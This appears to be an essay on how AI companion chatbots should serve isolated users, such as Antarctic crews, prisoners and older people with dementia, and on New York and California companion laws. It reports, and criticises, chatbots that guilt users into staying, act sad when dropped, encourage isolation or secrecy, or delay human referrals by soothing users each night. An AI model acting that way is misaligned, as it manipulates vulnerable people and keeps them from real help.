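None of these participants were isolated, and they had used the chatbot for 15 minutes. A polar technician who has talked to the same companion since February might be more susceptible to guilt, or might have learned to ignore it. But if he stays another ten minutes whenever he tries to leave for dinner, he will soon be eating alone. When he says he is going, the assistant should answer only "Enjoy your dinner." A question at the end would be a milder way of keeping him there.

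The exception is a goodbye that sounds final. If a user who has been low for weeks thanks the assistant for everything and says goodbye, the assistant should ask directly whether they are thinking of killing themselves.

### Confusion and failing memory

New York's programme excludes people with dementia when it hands out ElliQ robots, but a user may develop dementia years later while still having the device. The first signs may appear in conversations with the assistant. A user might ask the same question four times in an hour, mention taking her morning pills twice, or start calling the device by her sister's name.

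Suppose she asks when her husband will be home, and the stored notes show that he died six years ago. "He'll be back soon" would be a lie, and she might wait up for him. Telling her that he died every time she asks could make her grieve all over again. To avoid both, the assistant could say, "I'm the computer on your table, and I can't see Frank. You're thinking about him tonight. Anna is coming at four tomorrow, and she knew him well." If she asks outright whether he is dead, the assistant should tell her gently and offer to ring Anna.

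The assistant can't diagnose dementia and shouldn't try. It can describe what happened, in plain terms, to a person the user chose while she was well: "She asked for Frank five times today. Last month she didn't ask at all." Confusion that comes on within hours or days may signal an infection or another urgent illness, so the assistant should send the message the same day.

A user in this state also can't give fresh consent to most things. She may no longer understand that a company stores what she tells the assistant, even if she agreed to this four years ago. Whoever looks after her affairs should review the arrangement, and the assistant should stop asking about money, passwords and family secrets.

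### A crisis with no outside help

Suppose Marco, a technician at a station on the Antarctic plateau, writes to an assistant at two in the morning in August that he keeps thinking about walking out into the cold and not coming back. Assistants usually reply with a hotline number. Even if he gets through, the person who answers can't send an ambulance to the station.

When a member of a twelve-person crew makes a remark that could be a suicide threat or a bad joke, the assistant should first ask whether he means to kill himself, and whether he means to do it tonight. Asking takes a few seconds, while a false alarm would affect how the crew treats him for months. If he says that the thought comes and goes and he has no plan, the assistant can urge him to see the station doctor in the morning and offer to help him write the first sentence of what he will say. If he says he may do it tonight,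 someone has to go to his room.

The doctor is two doors away and can act, so the assistant should ask Marco to knock on the doctor's door. If he won't, it should tell him that it is messaging the doctor, and send this: "Please go to Marco's room now. He says he may walk out into the cold tonight. He knows I've sent this." The doctor needs no more than that at two in the morning, and the assistant should not share its eight months of conversations with Marco about his marriage. The assistant also needs the station leader as a second contact who can act, in case the doctor is asleep with earplugs in or is the person Marco has fallen out with.

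The assistant next has to tell Marco the truth, for example, "I've sent the doctor a message, but I can't tell whether she's read it. If she isn't here in five minutes, bang on Luc's wall." It should then keep answering until somebody arrives. If it can't send alerts, it has to say so at once, so that he doesn't wait for help that nobody has called.

Most of this depends on preparation. An emailed alert is useless if the doctor doesn't read it until morning, so the crew should test the alarm before the last plane leaves and agree, while everyone is well, on what will trigger it. The doctor can get advice from a psychiatrist by satellite the next day, and may have suitable drugs. According to Smith, at least 24 astronauts on 20 missions have taken psychiatric medication.

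A volunteer in a simulated mission can also stop the simulation. The assistant should tell the volunteer this plainly and drop any pretence of a communication delay. For an old person at home, the hotline is a reasonable suggestion, but it shouldn't be the only one if a neighbour has a key. The alert can go to that neighbour or, as with the Korean care calls, to a social worker.

Monteith warns that a chatbot may delay a referral to a human while a patient's depression and suicidal thoughts get worse. Because no single night looks like an emergency, a companion that is good at calming someone down each night could cause this delay in any setting.

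### When telling someone may bring punishment

A prisoner may be afraid of the people who could save his life. If he writes that he wants to die, he may expect officers to move him to a barer cell, take his belongings or accuse him of trying to get out of solitary. Some prisoners do hurt themselves to get out of solitary, as the New York jail study noted, and this makes it easier for staff to disbelieve the others.

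The assistant should tell a prisoner before any crisis when it will alert staff. On the first day, it could write: "If you tell me you're about to kill yourself, this system alerts the nurse and the duty officer. They'll see that message, and nothing else you've written." It may include the second sentence only if the prison has agreed to that limit and the software enforces it. If officers can search everything he writes, the assistant must tell him that instead.

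A prisoner who knows that the chatbot can alert staff may keep quiet. Keeping everything he says secret would be worse, because he could describe a plan to harm himself to the only listener he has and nobody would come. The prison should make the alert less frightening by sending it to health staff as well as officers and barring its use in disciplinary hearings. It should also log response times and open the log to outside inspectors, so they can check whether anyone came. A prison that won't accept those terms can still offer a chatbot for Spanish lessons, but shouldn't advertise it as something to confide in.

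Astronauts who fear losing their next flight face a milder version of the same problem. An agency could help by sending the alerts to a doctor who has no say in crew selection.

### Going home

There appears to be no research on how people stop using a companion when their isolation ends, so this suggestion is based on reasoning. The cook at Concordia knows in September that he will be home in November. From then on, the assistant could ask him more about the people he is going back to. When he complains about the new station leader, it might ask whether he would like to tell his wife about it, and offer to save a short note for him.

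A few weeks before he leaves, he should decide which of the notes to keep and which to delete. From a date he picks, the assistant should no longer start conversations, but it should still answer if he writes. Forcing him to stop writing would be heavy-handed, and the first weeks at home may be hard, since even a supermarket can be overwhelming after nine months with the same eleven people.

Prisoners have less control over the timing. A chatbot tied to the prison phone system may stop working on the day of release, just before the weeks when the North Carolina study found extra overdose deaths among people who had been in solitary. A service that knows the release date should help the prisoner write down on paper beforehand a place to sleep the first night, a clinic and two people who have agreed to answer their phones.

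### When a companion changes or closes

Companies have already altered and withdrawn companions that people were attached to. De Freitas and colleagues recount that users described reactions resembling grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, describes how people tried to recreate a model that OpenAI was about to retire and that their protests had saved once before. These users could complain to each other online, but someone who loses a companion while in a cell or a snowed-in house may have nobody to tell.

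A sealed station can avoid most of this disruption by running a model on its own computer and not updating it until spring. Slightly better answers don't justify a July update that makes the assistant brisker or more flattering, unless the update also fixes something dangerous. For services that depend on a company's servers, the contract should require several months' notice before the service ends and a copy of the user's notes in a readable form. The agency that supplied the device should tell the user in person and have somebody visit in the week the service stops. The assistant should also give the date and the reason, without a dramatic farewell or false statements such as "I'll miss you."

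*Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) reports that Clara Xie, a doctoral student, is asking older people what should happen to a companion robot, and the secrets it stores, after its owner dies. "We don't know the answers," Xie said.

Until there are better answers, the agency could ask each user, when it delivers the device, what should happen to their conversations after they die, and record the choice as it would a next of kin. Deletion seems the right default, since a woman who complained to her robot about her daughter for three years presumably didn't intend her daughter to read it. Someone should also quickly switch off the device's scheduled greetings, so that the daughter doesn't hear it wish her mother good morning while she is clearing the kitchen.

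### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, both publish guidelines that cover some of this conduct. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, its models should support and respect users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs. OpenAI has also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also from OpenAI, adds a commitment to aim for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit the user, so a model that followed it wouldn't pressure users to stay when they want to end a conversation.

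OpenAI's definition of reliance fits isolated people fairly well. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI uses the term for signs of an unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. But a man in solitary confinement who talks to ChatGPT all night isn't replacing support he could have had.

The response OpenAI trains ChatGPT to give suits isolated users less well. When a user seems to treat ChatGPT as a main source of emotional support, it is supposed to encourage the user to contact people offline and seek professional help. For a prisoner or a widow with no family, a chatbot may be the main source of support every night, so ChatGPT would keep repeating advice the user can't take. It would work better if ChatGPT first asked whom the user could reach.

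The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 takes a slightly different position. It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, and allows Claude to give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. This leaves more room for the widow, but Claude has to judge whether she would endorse her reliance on reflection. That is hard to do from one conversation, since a user who has just felt better for talking will usually endorse talking.

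Neither company's approach replaces the file of local facts, because general respect for real-world relationships doesn't give the model details such as the nurse's visit at seven.

### Companion laws in New York and California

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*. It probably covers ElliQ. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) contains the rules on reminders, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* contains those on suicidal users. California passed its first law on companion chatbots in 2025, and LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025) contains the text.

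California and New York both added much stricter rules for children in 2026. CalMatters' *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) covers California's rules, which OpenAI supported, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives the wording. New York's governor signed a ban on twelve "unsafe" features on 28 October, as Levy reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists the features.

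| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Telling adults that it is software | At the start (once a day is enough), then at least every three hours in a continuing conversation | Only if a reasonable person would take it for a human |
| If a user talks of suicide | Refer to a hotline, text line "or other appropriate crisis services" | Refer to crisis services, including a hotline or text line |
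| Adults whose age the company hasn't established | From January 2027: no unprompted questions about feelings, no use of personal matters from earlier sessions | From July 2027: no lasting memory, one hour a session, two hours a day |
| Systems for an employer's own staff | Exempt if a business uses them solely for internal purposes | Exempt from the children's rules if only staff can use them, at work |

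Neither law applies in Antarctica, because each covers only users within its own state. A polar crew gets these protections only if a company includes them in its product for users everywhere.

The reminder every three hours suits a teenager who spends whole evenings with one character. Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* quotes a lawmaker named Bores, who argues that the interruption can break up a growing attachment. The average ElliQ user talks to the robot in short bursts, so she will usually get only the daily notice. The reminder also seems unlikely to change much for a crew member who has known all along that the companion is software and is attached to it anyway.

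In a prison, the notice that the user isn't communicating with a human could mislead him, because he could easily take it to mean that no human will see what he writes. An operator should also state who can read the conversation, although the law doesn't require this. A man who has spent three hours working up to a confession shouldn't get a stock reminder halfway through it. Since the law sets only a maximum gap between reminders, the software can give the reminder early, at a pause.

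For someone with a failing memory, scheduled reminders that the device is not a person come too rarely on some days and upset her needlessly on others. She needs a plain answer when she mistakes the device for her sister. California's rule helps her even less, because it requires notice only if a reasonable person would be misled, so a company could owe a confused 85-year-old no notice even if she took the voice for a human.

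The two states' rules on suicide differ in a similar way. New York's seems to allow a referral to "other appropriate crisis services", which could include a prison nurse or an on-call doctor. California's, read literally, calls for a referral to a hotline or text line even if the user can't contact one. A California operator could still comply while listing the nurse first. From July 2027, companies in California must also report how many crisis referrals they made in the past year, but this count won't measure how many of those users could contact the service.

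Some of the protections for children would also suit isolated adults. New York bars companion chatbots from making emotional appeals to minors, or encouraging them to isolate themselves or keep their conversations secret. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a memo by the bill's sponsor that describes chatbots acting sad when young users drop them. California requires reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from discouraging children from taking breaks. Yet neither state's companion law forbids a company from using these tactics on a lonely man of 70 once it has confirmed his age.

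Other rules written for children would remove features that make a companion useful to an isolated adult. New York's ban would stop a device from asking an old woman on Thursday about the hospital appointment she mentioned on Wednesday morning. California's default limit of two hours a day would cut off a prisoner who has twenty-two hours a day to fill. Adults can avoid both limits only if the company establishes their age, and New York doesn't accept a user's own statement of it. A county office or prison already knows its users' ages and can arrange the age check before handing over the device. If it doesn't, an 84-year-old's companion could stop remembering her son's name in January.
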